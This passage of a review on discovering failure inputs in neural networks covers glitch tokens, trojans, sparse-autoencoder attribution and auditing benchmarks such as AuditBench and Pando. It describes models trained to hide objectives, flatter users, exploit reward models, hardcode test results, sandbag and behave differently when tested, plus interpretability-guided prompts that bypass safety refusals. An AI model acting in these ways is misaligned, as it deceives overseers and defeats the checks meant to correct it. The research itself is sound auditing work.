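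The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, has also studied trojan detection through its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026). One of TrojAI's testing teams included all four members of Moore's team.

### How much a planted fault resembles a real one

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that trojans may be much easier to find than natural faults, because training on poisoned data tends to produce a very strong association between trigger and answer. The patch triggers worked on 92% to 98% of pictures, whereas few of SNAFUE's natural patches worked on even half. Still, there is little reason to trust a tool to find natural faults if it misses a trojan this strong.

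Natural faults might be easier to find than planted trojans in one respect. A single picture triggers a patch trojan, and the tester has to name it. Many related inputs may trigger a natural fault, so a tester who finds any one of them has a working attack. On the benchmark, finding something that only resembles the trigger earns no credit unless it leads a person to the right option.

The benchmark also made the task easier by giving every method the target class and, for trojans restricted to one source class, the source class too. With 1,000 classes, there are 999,000 ordered pairs, and a tester facing an unfamiliar network does not know which to examine. In the copy/paste experiments, people or programs chose pairs of similar classes. That would not have helped here, because the targets were random and a trojan could link classes as different as wallets and orangutans.

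Multiple choice also makes the task easier. People don't have to think of the trigger themselves, and, as the TABOR results showed, a picture only has to look slightly more like the right option than like the other seven. Entrants did name the secret trojans, which had natural-feature triggers, without any options. But they were researchers who could rerun their tools and test their hunches, while the survey participants had ten pictures and one chance.

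The benchmark is therefore better for comparing tools than for estimating how often any of them would succeed on a real network. Casper and colleagues doubt that a poor score is strong evidence against a tool. A good score on the natural-feature trojans is stronger evidence in a tool's favor, especially on the four secret ones, although someone might have found the same triggers, such as spoons and chairs, by patiently looking through the misclassified validation photographs.

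## Failure inputs found inside language models

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe a failure that nobody planted. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), it answered "distribute". They had noticed the string while studying how GPT models store their vocabulary, before they had reason to think it would cause trouble.

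### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the smallest GPT-2 stores 768 numbers for each.

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbours that often occur together in a sample of text. For example, "t" and "h" might become "th", and then "th" and "e" might become "the". Any string that is frequent enough in the sample can become a token, including a user name. The intermediate pieces stay in the vocabulary even if they hardly ever occur alone.

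Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. Training then adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights. If a string was common in the tokenizer's text but missing from the model's training text, the model has a token for it but never learned how to use it.

### How the strange tokens turned up

Rumbelow and Watkins were adapting feature visualisation to language models so that they could search for the prompt most likely to produce a chosen word. Such a search has to move through the embedding space, so they examined how that space was organised by clustering the tokens and looking up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. Over many runs they kept getting the same handful of odd strings, unrelated to the clusters, instead of the typical members they expected.

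They correctly guessed that many of these tokens lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, after first guessing wrongly that the tokens had the shortest embeddings. In GPT-J, an open model that uses the same vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the five tokens closest to the average.

A web search revealed little about the strings, and ChatGPT could not repeat most of them when asked. An older GPT-3 model responded with evasions, insults and unrelated words. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", it answered about equally often that the user was not a robot and that the user was a banana.

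They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each token in the vocabulary, and it repeated all but a few thousand. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens. About 241 of these were fragments that the model completed, such as "bsite", which it repeated as "website". The other 133 or so caused the stranger behaviour.

Many of the strange strings seemed to come from the back ends of online shops, Reddit threads or computer game logs. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the text used to build the tokenizer had included such material, while the model's more carefully selected training text had not.

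Inspecting the embeddings gave researchers a reason to ask a model to repeat its own vocabulary. The test of the whole vocabulary was a black-box search that took only about 50,000 short prompts, and it would have found the same tokens without the embeddings. Inspection also suggested what to test in the case of the baseball in the activation atlas, but the argument for inspection is stronger here because the failure was previously undocumented and affected a widely used product. Researchers did not need access to that product for the inspection, since the embeddings of open models pointed to strings that made closed ones fail.

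### Reading the fault from the weights

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) turned this chance discovery into a procedure. They call a token under-trained if it appeared rarely or never in the model's training data, and look for two signs of this in the weights.

The first trace is a short embedding. In most models, the training text affects a token's input embedding only when the token appears in it. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If each step shortened an unused token's embedding by 0.01%, less than 1% of its original length would remain after 50,000 steps.

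This does not work for models that use one table of embeddings for both input and output. At every step, such a model scores every token as a possible next word, and training pushes down the scores of the wrong ones. A token that is never the right answer is always pushed in much the same direction, so unused tokens end up pointing the same way. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and call the result u. They then measure how far each embedding e points away from it:

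distance = 1 − (e · u) ÷ (length of e × length of u)

Suppose u is (−3, 4). An embedding of (−2, 3) has a distance of 0.002 from u, so its token is suspect. An embedding of (4, 3) has a distance of 1, so its token is probably fine.

Neither measure proves that a token causes trouble. Land and Bartolo therefore take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and prompt the model to repeat each token. They count a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

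To find out how much the 2% limit misses, they ran the prompts on 49,575 tokens of OLMo, a model with public training data. The full test confirmed 191 failures, and 175 of them (92%) were among the 993 tokens (2%) that looked most suspicious from the weights. A random 993 would have contained about four. The measures also closely tracked how often each token occurred in OLMo's training data, which supports Rumbelow and Watkins's explanation.

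| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 639 | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |

The first three rows show the effect of training a tokenizer and its model on different text. GPT-J's developers reused GPT-2's tokenizer but trained the model on different data, and GPT-J has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, has only ten. For Qwen, more than two thirds of the tested tokens failed, so the 2% limit probably left out many others.

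The tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, was trained on public data, so Land and Bartolo were able to trace some of its tokens to their origin. Several long tokens came from a single document that repeated a very long variable name to illustrate a rule in Java. Other tokens, related to Swiss German dialects, came from a list of Wordle solutions.

The search for failing tokens in closed models had to rely on tokenizers and on results from related open models. All OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens that had failed in open models with the same tokenizer. For Claude 2.1, the candidates were long tokens in a published tokenizer that were part of even longer tokens. Some of these caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different tokenizer.

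### Which models researchers have checked since

Later researchers have tried to find these tokens with fewer prompts. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced GlitchHunter, which relies on the fact that these tokens tend to cluster in the embedding space. It needed 73% fewer queries than testing every token, but found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradient instead of such patterns to choose which tokens to try. It looks for tokens that leave the model as uncertain as possible about what comes next. On ten models, it was more accurate than earlier methods and needed fewer queries. A gradient attack can therefore find this failure efficiently now that people know it exists.

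Plain testing can also find failure inputs. In January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* reported a search that used DeepSeek's vocabulary but not its weights. After filtering out most of the Chinese and broken characters, the tester asked DeepSeek-V3 twice to repeat each of the remaining 70,698 tokens. Many failures were fragments, such as "CHANTABILITY", which the model completed to "MERCHANTABILITY". More strangely, it repeated "Nameeee" as arrows, emojis or acronyms. Roughly a hundred more failures involved tokens in languages other than English, mostly Cebuano and other languages of the Philippines. The project took about a day and cost very little, so repeating this kind of search on a new model probably doesn't require embeddings.

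Embeddings are more useful when they come from an open relative of a closed model. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models share a tokenizer with GPT-5. In gpt-oss, many tokens from Chinese gambling and adult websites, along with some Abkhaz words, have unusually long embeddings, which is the opposite of Land and Bartolo's first trace. When a tester asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word. It also failed to translate many of the Chinese tokens, while Claude 4, tested as a control, translated them correctly every time.

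In the broadest recent check, *GlitchPatch* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues asked each of ten models to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters.

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed to repeat | Failed at least one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 22,026 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 | 20,444 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 29,451 |
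| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 36,045 |

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens for the closely related Llama 3 8B, about a twentieth of the number that Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat in Tang and colleagues' test. This difference does not mean that the problem has become much worse, because Land and Bartolo tested only 2% of the vocabulary, left out broken characters, and confirmed a token only if the model gave it almost no probability. Tang and colleagues count any inexact copy as a failure, so their totals probably include many fragments like "bsite".

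Their repair provides the best evidence that the token causes the failure. A token's text can usually be built from other tokens in the vocabulary, just as "the" can be built from "t" and "he". For each faulty token, they searched for a sequence of healthy tokens that spells the same text, and substituted it before the model processed the prompt. This fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average. The text and the model's weights stayed the same, so the only difference was how the text was split into tokens.

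Faulty tokens also cause errors in tasks other than repetition. One model mistook "fortawesome", a single token, for a fort-building game, but correctly described it as an icon library when the name had a space in the middle. On 2,000 faulty tokens from each of five models, the repair raised accuracy from 45% to 68% across three tasks: answering questions about names, copying text exactly and completing code. In an earlier paper, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the group reported that such tokens can also weaken safety training. The group informed nine model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

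Tang and colleagues cite Claude Opus 5 as another current model with the problem, but that example involves ordinary words rather than a rare token. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes the phrase "see the below" followed by a dash. The model responded as if it were continuing the user's unfinished prompt. A user noticed this in the model's answers.

### The 9.11 error

Researchers can also start from a known failure and look for the neurons behind it. By 2024, people had noticed that several language models ranked 9.11 above 9.8. That year Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, studied the error in Llama 3.1 8B with a tool that describes neurons and groups them by subject. Some of the neurons active on the question responded to Bible verses, and others to dates such as 11 September. In both verse numbers and dates, 11 comes after 8. When Transluce switched off the neurons for Bible verses,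 the model answered correctly.

This repair is good evidence that the neurons contributed to the error, but the mistake was already known. Finding failure inputs requires predicting mistakes that people have not yet seen. Mu and Andreas predicted one on a small scale when they interpreted a neuron for "nobody" before writing the sentence about the ladies.

The explanation makes testable predictions. No book of the Bible has 250 chapters, and 250.11 is not a date, so the model should do better on 250.8 and 250.11 than on 9.8 and 9.11. Mentioning scripture or a calendar before the question should make the error more common, and mentioning prices should make it rarer. If these predictions held on a few hundred pairs of numbers, inspecting the neurons would have led to new failing prompts.

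A simpler explanation is that the model compares the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, 11 against 8, as children sometimes do. This also predicts the error for 250.8 and 250.11, and one can think of it without inspecting any neurons. Both explanations could be partly right, since switching off some neurons can correct an error that several causes contributed to.

Finding more failing pairs is also easy without any explanation. A program could try all 81,000 ways to combine a whole number from 1 to 100 with one decimal from .1 to .9 and another from .10 to .99. The neurons are more likely to help with the surrounding words, because there are too many possible sentences to try.

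### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Many researchers now prefer the features of sparse autoencoders to single neurons. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used these features at OpenAI to investigate two misbehaving models. Training on inaccurate health information had made the first model misbehave on many other subjects too. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they collected prompts that it sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, which gave them 35 pairs of answers from the first and 148 from the second.

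Their autoencoders typically have two million features, too many to remove one at a time. They therefore estimate how much each feature contributed to an answer:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā is the average over many prompts, and d is the direction that represents the feature. g is the gradient of the loss, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. The formula resembles the attribution used in the activation atlas, but its baseline is an average activation instead of zero.

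Suppose a feature is 2 above its average, and the gradient along its direction is −0.2 for the bad answer and +0.1 for the good one. The attributions are then 0.4 and −0.2. Returning the feature to its average should make the bad answer less likely and the good answer more likely, and the difference of 0.6 measures how much the feature shifts the model toward the bad answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over the pairs and kept the 100 features with the largest averages.

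They then tested each feature by steering, either suppressing it in the misbehaving model or adding it to a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. Many of the features changed the behaviour more than random features typically did. The list also contained more effective features than a list based on how differently the two models activated each feature.

The same feature ranked first for both models. It is most active on heated political writing and was named "provocative". Adding it to the well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% in the first case and undesirable endorsements by 40% in the second.

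The work explains bad behaviour on prompts already known to produce it, and does not report a new failing prompt. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can produce, so it is weaker evidence about prompts than about mechanisms. But the provocative feature suggests an experiment in which a tester puts a furious political passage before an ordinary question and checks whether misaligned answers become more common. Joyful passages of the same length would be a suitable control, since any emotional text might have some effect.

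Attribution may also be the wrong way to rank features for this purpose. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that a gradient alone identifies features that could cause an answer, while attribution identifies those that were also active and therefore probably did cause it. Explaining an old failure requires attribution, but the gradient alone may be better for finding new ones, because a feature with a large gradient that was inactive in all the collected prompts indicates a kind of text that nobody has tried.

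An attribution graph extends the method to chains of features. It shows which features raise or lower the activity of others as the model answers a single prompt. In 2025, Anthropic used such graphs to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku invented facts about people. Features for declining to answer seemed to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The model invented facts when the name was familiar but the model lacked the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write.

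The graph suggests where to look for more examples of language models making up references, a failure users already knew about. A tester could choose names that strongly activate the familiarity features but have little written about them, and compare the model's answers with its answers about completely unknown names, which it should decline to discuss.

AI laboratories have also used internal features in the safety tests they publish with new models. In tests for the 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic suppressed representations linked to the model recognising that it was being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Testers can learn from such a result that their prompts are too obviously artificial, but they still have to write more realistic ones themselves.

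In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2025), Winninger, Addad and Kapusta used knowledge of a model's internal representations to find prompts that bypass its safety refusals. They found these prompts faster than a gradient search guided only by the model's output, but they tested only small open models.

### Features that change when the model does not

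Hypotheses based on sparse autoencoders depend on a second network, the autoencoder, which adversarial inputs can disrupt separately from the language model. In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Li, Srinivas and colleagues found that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input could alter which features appeared active while barely changing the language model's own activations.

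This can happen because an autoencoder uses a rule to select which features count as active. Some versions keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. In the following invented example, the autoencoder keeps two.

| Feature | Strength in original prompt | Strength after changing one word |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 3.50 | 3.49 |
| Outrage | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| Complaint | 1.99 | 2.01 |

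The active features change from "politics" and "outrage" to "politics" and "complaint". No strength changes by more than about 1%, and the model may well give the same answer. But a researcher who sees only the list of active features would conclude that the outrage had disappeared.

This can mislead a researcher looking for failure inputs. They may write a hundred outraged prompts that all work normally because "outrage" happened to make the list for one failing prompt, or abandon a correct hypothesis because "outrage" narrowly missed the list for the next one. An automatic search for prompts that activate a suspicious feature is at particular risk, because it may find text that activates the feature in the autoencoder but has no effect on the language model.

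Dupre la Tour and Mossing's calculation avoids part of the problem. They measure how far the model's activations point in a feature's direction and ignore the step that decides whether the feature is active, so a 1% change in the activations has only a small effect on the result. Averaging over many tokens and prompts reduces the noise further. Feature names are still uncertain, since a label such as "provocative" is based on the examples that activate the feature most and on the text the model produces when steered with it.

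Li and colleagues searched for the most misleading changes, so ordinary rewording may do less damage. A researcher can check this by rewording a failing prompt twenty times and keeping only the features that are active in nearly every version that still fails. They can then test whether these features predict the model's failures by comparing prompts written to activate them with similar prompts that don't. Under-trained tokens are easier to work with because their embeddings are stored in the weights and don't change with the rest of the prompt.

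## The same search with and without access to internals

Most researchers who found a failure by inspecting a model's internals did not check whether testers without this access would have found it given the same time and computing power. A few studies have compared searches with and without this access, mostly on language models. The searches without access usually did at least as well, although the two kinds of search rarely had equal resources.

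### Timing people with and without a tool

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how long people needed to find one failure. Their classifier read three sentences of a story and a possible fourth, and had to reject the fourth if it described an injury to a character. Contractors tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would accept, and could check its score after every attempt.

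In part of the experiment, the contractors also had a tool that used the classifier's gradients to highlight the words with the most influence on the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements from another language model, starting with the one that lowered the score most.

The table gives the average number of minutes per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

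| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| Retrained on earlier failures | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

The tool cut the time needed by more than a third on both classifiers, and contractors found the work much more frustrating without it. But only the highlighting, which uses gradients, depends on the classifier's internals. A program can rank replacement words by running the classifier on each one, and it could find influential words by deleting them one at a time and rerunning the classifier. The ranked replacements probably account for much of the benefit, because they let a person lower the score step by step without understanding why it falls. A group with the highlighting but no replacements would have shown how much the gradients contributed.

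### AuditBench: 56 models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an automated investigator do the search in *AuditBench*. They first trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to it, using either a milder method that trained them on answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, or a stricter one, called KTO, that also penalised answers that did. Combining these gives four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

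The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write 25,000 tokens before it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 tool configurations, running each one 16 times per model. In the default configuration, the agent could only chat with the model, and each of the other 12 added one tool.

Three of the black-box techniques change how the model receives its prompt. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. User sampling makes the model write the next user message instead of a reply, and text completion removes the chat format so that the model continues raw text. The agent could use each technique alone or with a second language model that writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them and returns the results. The last black-box tool gave the agent transcripts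 from Petri, an automated tester that holds long conversations with a model.

Five tools used the model's internals. One listed the active sparse autoencoder features. The logit lens showed which words scored highest at an intermediate layer. The third was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The last two steered the model, one towards honesty and the other towards the way it answers after a revealing prefill.

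| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Text completion with helper | 58.0 |
| User sampling with helper | 53.2 |
| Prefilling with helper | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three techniques without helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

Without the helper, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so the variety and number of prompts mattered more than the technique. This result is more striking because Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models to resist being exposed by prompts and prefills, but not by tools that read activations.

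### Where the internal tools helped

On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against admissions, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone and 86.6% for text completion with a helper. On models that had learned from conversations, the internal tools made almost no difference after the milder training. After the stricter training, they made the agent worse by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stricter training, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

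In one example, a model had learned to express scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The agent noticed this in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in eight using autoencoder features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the bias appeared.

However, prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, and the activation oracle succeeded in 14. The researchers had also tuned their tools on a group of 12 models that included this one, so the tools may do less well on an unfamiliar model. None of the internal tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. User sampling with a helper worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs after the milder training, because the model wrote user messages from people who said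 they worked at Anthropic.

### Why a useful signal did not always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent and found that some produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. They give three reasons for this failure.

In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. When agents could prefill the model's response, they often started it with words the model would probably have written anyway.

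Tools also distracted agents. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and agents followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with no extra tool.

The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known fault is easier than guessing an unknown one. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder's listed features included the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for that kind of cheating. The agent similarly misread black-box evidence when it mistook a model's growing enthusiasm, described in Petri's summaries, for flattery.

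The experiment's design probably contributed too. The autoencoder, the activation oracle and the logit lens always used the same 50 generic prompts, whereas a helper could write 100 new ones at every call and follow hints from the agent. Tool output did not count towards the limit of 25,000 tokens. The tools therefore differed in the variety of their prompts as well as in their access to internals. Running the autoencoder on the helper's prompts would show whether activations add anything when the prompts are equally varied.

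In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later used access to the weights differently. They trained a small add-on for Llama 3.3 on about 600 models with known behaviours, so that each model would describe its own behaviour. A tester attaches the add-on to a new model and asks it how it behaves. The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with this method, which Shenoy and colleagues compare with 53% for the best earlier tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that used internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the data for the stricter training, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The success rate for text completion with a helper is now 58.0%, so it is unclear which method is better.

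### A hidden objective and the data that taught it

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had four human teams investigate a model that exploited errors in a reward model (the program that scores answers during training) and concealed this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams detected the objective.

The teams had different access, so the result does not show how much interpretability contributed. Access to the training data could also explain the result. An open replica of this model learned its behaviour partly from synthetic documents, and anyone who can search documents that describe a fault can find it without inspecting activations. To separate the two explanations, some teams would need the weights without the data, and others the data without the weights.

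Later work suggests that the training data are useful but not essential. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Agents with these descriptions did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data.

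Shenoy and colleagues used their add-on to ask the open replica 100 general questions. The answers revealed 16 of the model's 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without the add-on. None of the answers mentioned the objective behind these behaviours, which was to score well with the reward model.

In a separate game run by the UK AI Security Institute, ten methods, including prompting, training-based methods and probes of the models' internals, failed to reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed. With the add-on, these models described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, but similar models that did not deliberately underperform also described it in 15.8% of theirs.

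### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Planted behaviours can make both kinds of search look better than they are. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault may produce a similar document when it continues raw text, which helps to explain the 86.6% for text completion. Training data usually contains no such documents about a natural fault. Training on a narrow subject can also leave unusual activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes training that biased a model's activations towards its secret and made internal tools unrealistically effective. Even so, prefilling was better than the internal tools at uncovering secrets on direct questions.

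In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in 61 small models using seven training methods. The training method strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could detect a behaviour, and more realistic training often made detection harder. Some planted behaviours are also weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, and only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour.

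In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for failures nobody had planted. Their program runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, most from real conversations, and another model flags unexpected answers. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour returns.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a 50-line animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only one answer in 30 was wrong. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The misleading names play the same role as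 the pasted traffic light did for the bee, and the agent found them without reading any activations.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools for reading a model's internals. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. It did no better when it could also consult autoencoder features, an activation oracle or the activation descriptions of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The result was the same across two tested models, and also when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

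Their explanation is that planted behaviours often show up as a topic absent from the prompt, which a tool can flag as odd, while the cause of a natural failure is usually already in the prompt. The tools' output included both the parameter names and the wrong range, but did not link them as cause and effect. For edits that did change the behaviour, the activation descriptions included such a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The test excluded steering and other interventions because these come close to running the experiment itself.

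### Finding vision failures with generated pictures

Researchers can also find describable failures in image classifiers without access to their internals. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used an image generator to make realistic images of one class and collected those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. A captioning model described the failures, for example as a fly on a yellow flower against a green background. The generator then made new images from each description. If the classifier failed more often on these, the program shortened the description to find the part responsible.

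| Class → wrong answer | Added description | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat → snow leopard | The background is green | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly → bee | It is on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish → chainlink fence | It is in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

The classifier was about 500 times as likely to mistake a fly for a bee when the fly was on a flower. Wiles and colleagues also downloaded 30 real photographs for each of four search terms. The classifier mistook two of the flies on flowers for bees and four of the crayfish in nets for fences, but made neither mistake on ordinary photographs of flies and crayfish.

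These failures are more realistic than a bee with a traffic light pasted beside it, but much less frequent. Many copy/paste attacks fooled a classifier on at least half of the photographs, while a net fooled it on fewer than one crayfish in 50. The net may still matter more to someone repairing a classifier for ordinary use, because real crayfish are caught in nets.

Wiles and colleagues had to generate 1.4 million pictures of flies to get 20 examples of the chosen mistake. They note that following the classifier's gradient could produce failures more often. Access to the weights could therefore reduce the number of pictures needed, even if nobody interprets the weights.

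The generator also determines what the search can find. About 9% of the crayfish it drew were blue, although only about one real crayfish in 10,000 is, and it would almost never draw a whale next to a baseball. The program also missed a failure that is fairly easy to guess, which is that Persian cats in snow were classified as snow leopards. This happened in 0.016% of pictures, five times the rate for the green background that the program found.

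In a larger search, Wiles and colleagues used captions from 7,500 photographs known to be difficult for classifiers to generate 12,332 pictures that fooled a ResNet-50. A second ResNet-50, trained the same way from a different random start, failed on 78% of them. Most of these failures, unlike the igloo error, evidently come from the training data or the type of network.

### Failures nobody would think to test

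Supporters of inspection argue that it suggests tests nobody would otherwise run. The dollar signs that made CLIP misclassify images and the tokens that ChatGPT could not repeat support this. Few people would have thought to test either before someone looked at the neurons or embeddings.

Recent evidence is less favourable. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which activation descriptions had led researchers to the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Claude Opus could guess each of the four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. A tool could still save time by picking the right cause from a list of plausible guesses, but the three tools in their main experiment did not help with this.

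Black-box search also finds failures that people would be unlikely to predict. In another of their cases, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The cause was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the story stayed a comedy when "I love" replaced "I'm hooked on". Nobody had to think of that phrase, because it was in a prompt that the program happened to sample.

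But sampling finds a fault only if the prompts contain its trigger, and tens of thousands of ordinary conversations may not include a particular user name or a rare combination of topics. The argument for inspection is strongest for faults like these, which leave a trace in the weights but hardly ever appear in use. Under-trained tokens are a proven example. For more complicated faults, most of the evidence comes from faults that researchers planted.

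The case for automated prompting is that it is inexpensive and needs neither an autoencoder nor access to the weights. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' program costs one or two dollars, and a cheaper model can run successful investigations for less than a tenth of that.

AuditBench's headline results are weaker evidence for the claim about closed models than they first appear. Text completion, user sampling and prefilling all require control over the raw prompt or the start of the reply, which a plain chat interface does not provide. None of the 13 configurations gave the agent a tool that wrote a hundred ordinary chat messages. Petri is the closest to such a tool. Agents given its transcripts did slightly worse than agents without them, but its standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage and were not designed to cover all 14 behaviours.

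### Making the comparison fair

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled the comparison more tightly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as buying a car only if its price and age fall within certain limits. They also trained some of the models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. Every investigator saw the same ten decisions and had to predict others. Some investigators also saw the model's explanation or the output of one internal tool.

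The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| What the investigator saw | True explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and the best gradient method | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as using any internal tool. When it didn't, the gradient method helped by about four or five points, while the autoencoder features added nothing. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients measured how much each fact affected the decision. Most of the other tools mainly reflected which facts were in the prompt.

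The gradient method led by about ten points when there were only three decisions to learn from, and the gap narrowed as the number of decisions grew. Investigators also could not choose their questions. A tester who could change one fact at a time would learn directly which facts matter, and might not need gradients.

A budget should therefore include every run of the tested model, every call to a helper and the work of building the tools. An add-on trained on 600 models takes little work to apply to the next one, but training it is a lot of work if there is only one model to test. Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning the searches with and without access to internals, since the black-box tools in AuditBench showed no benefit until the helper was added.

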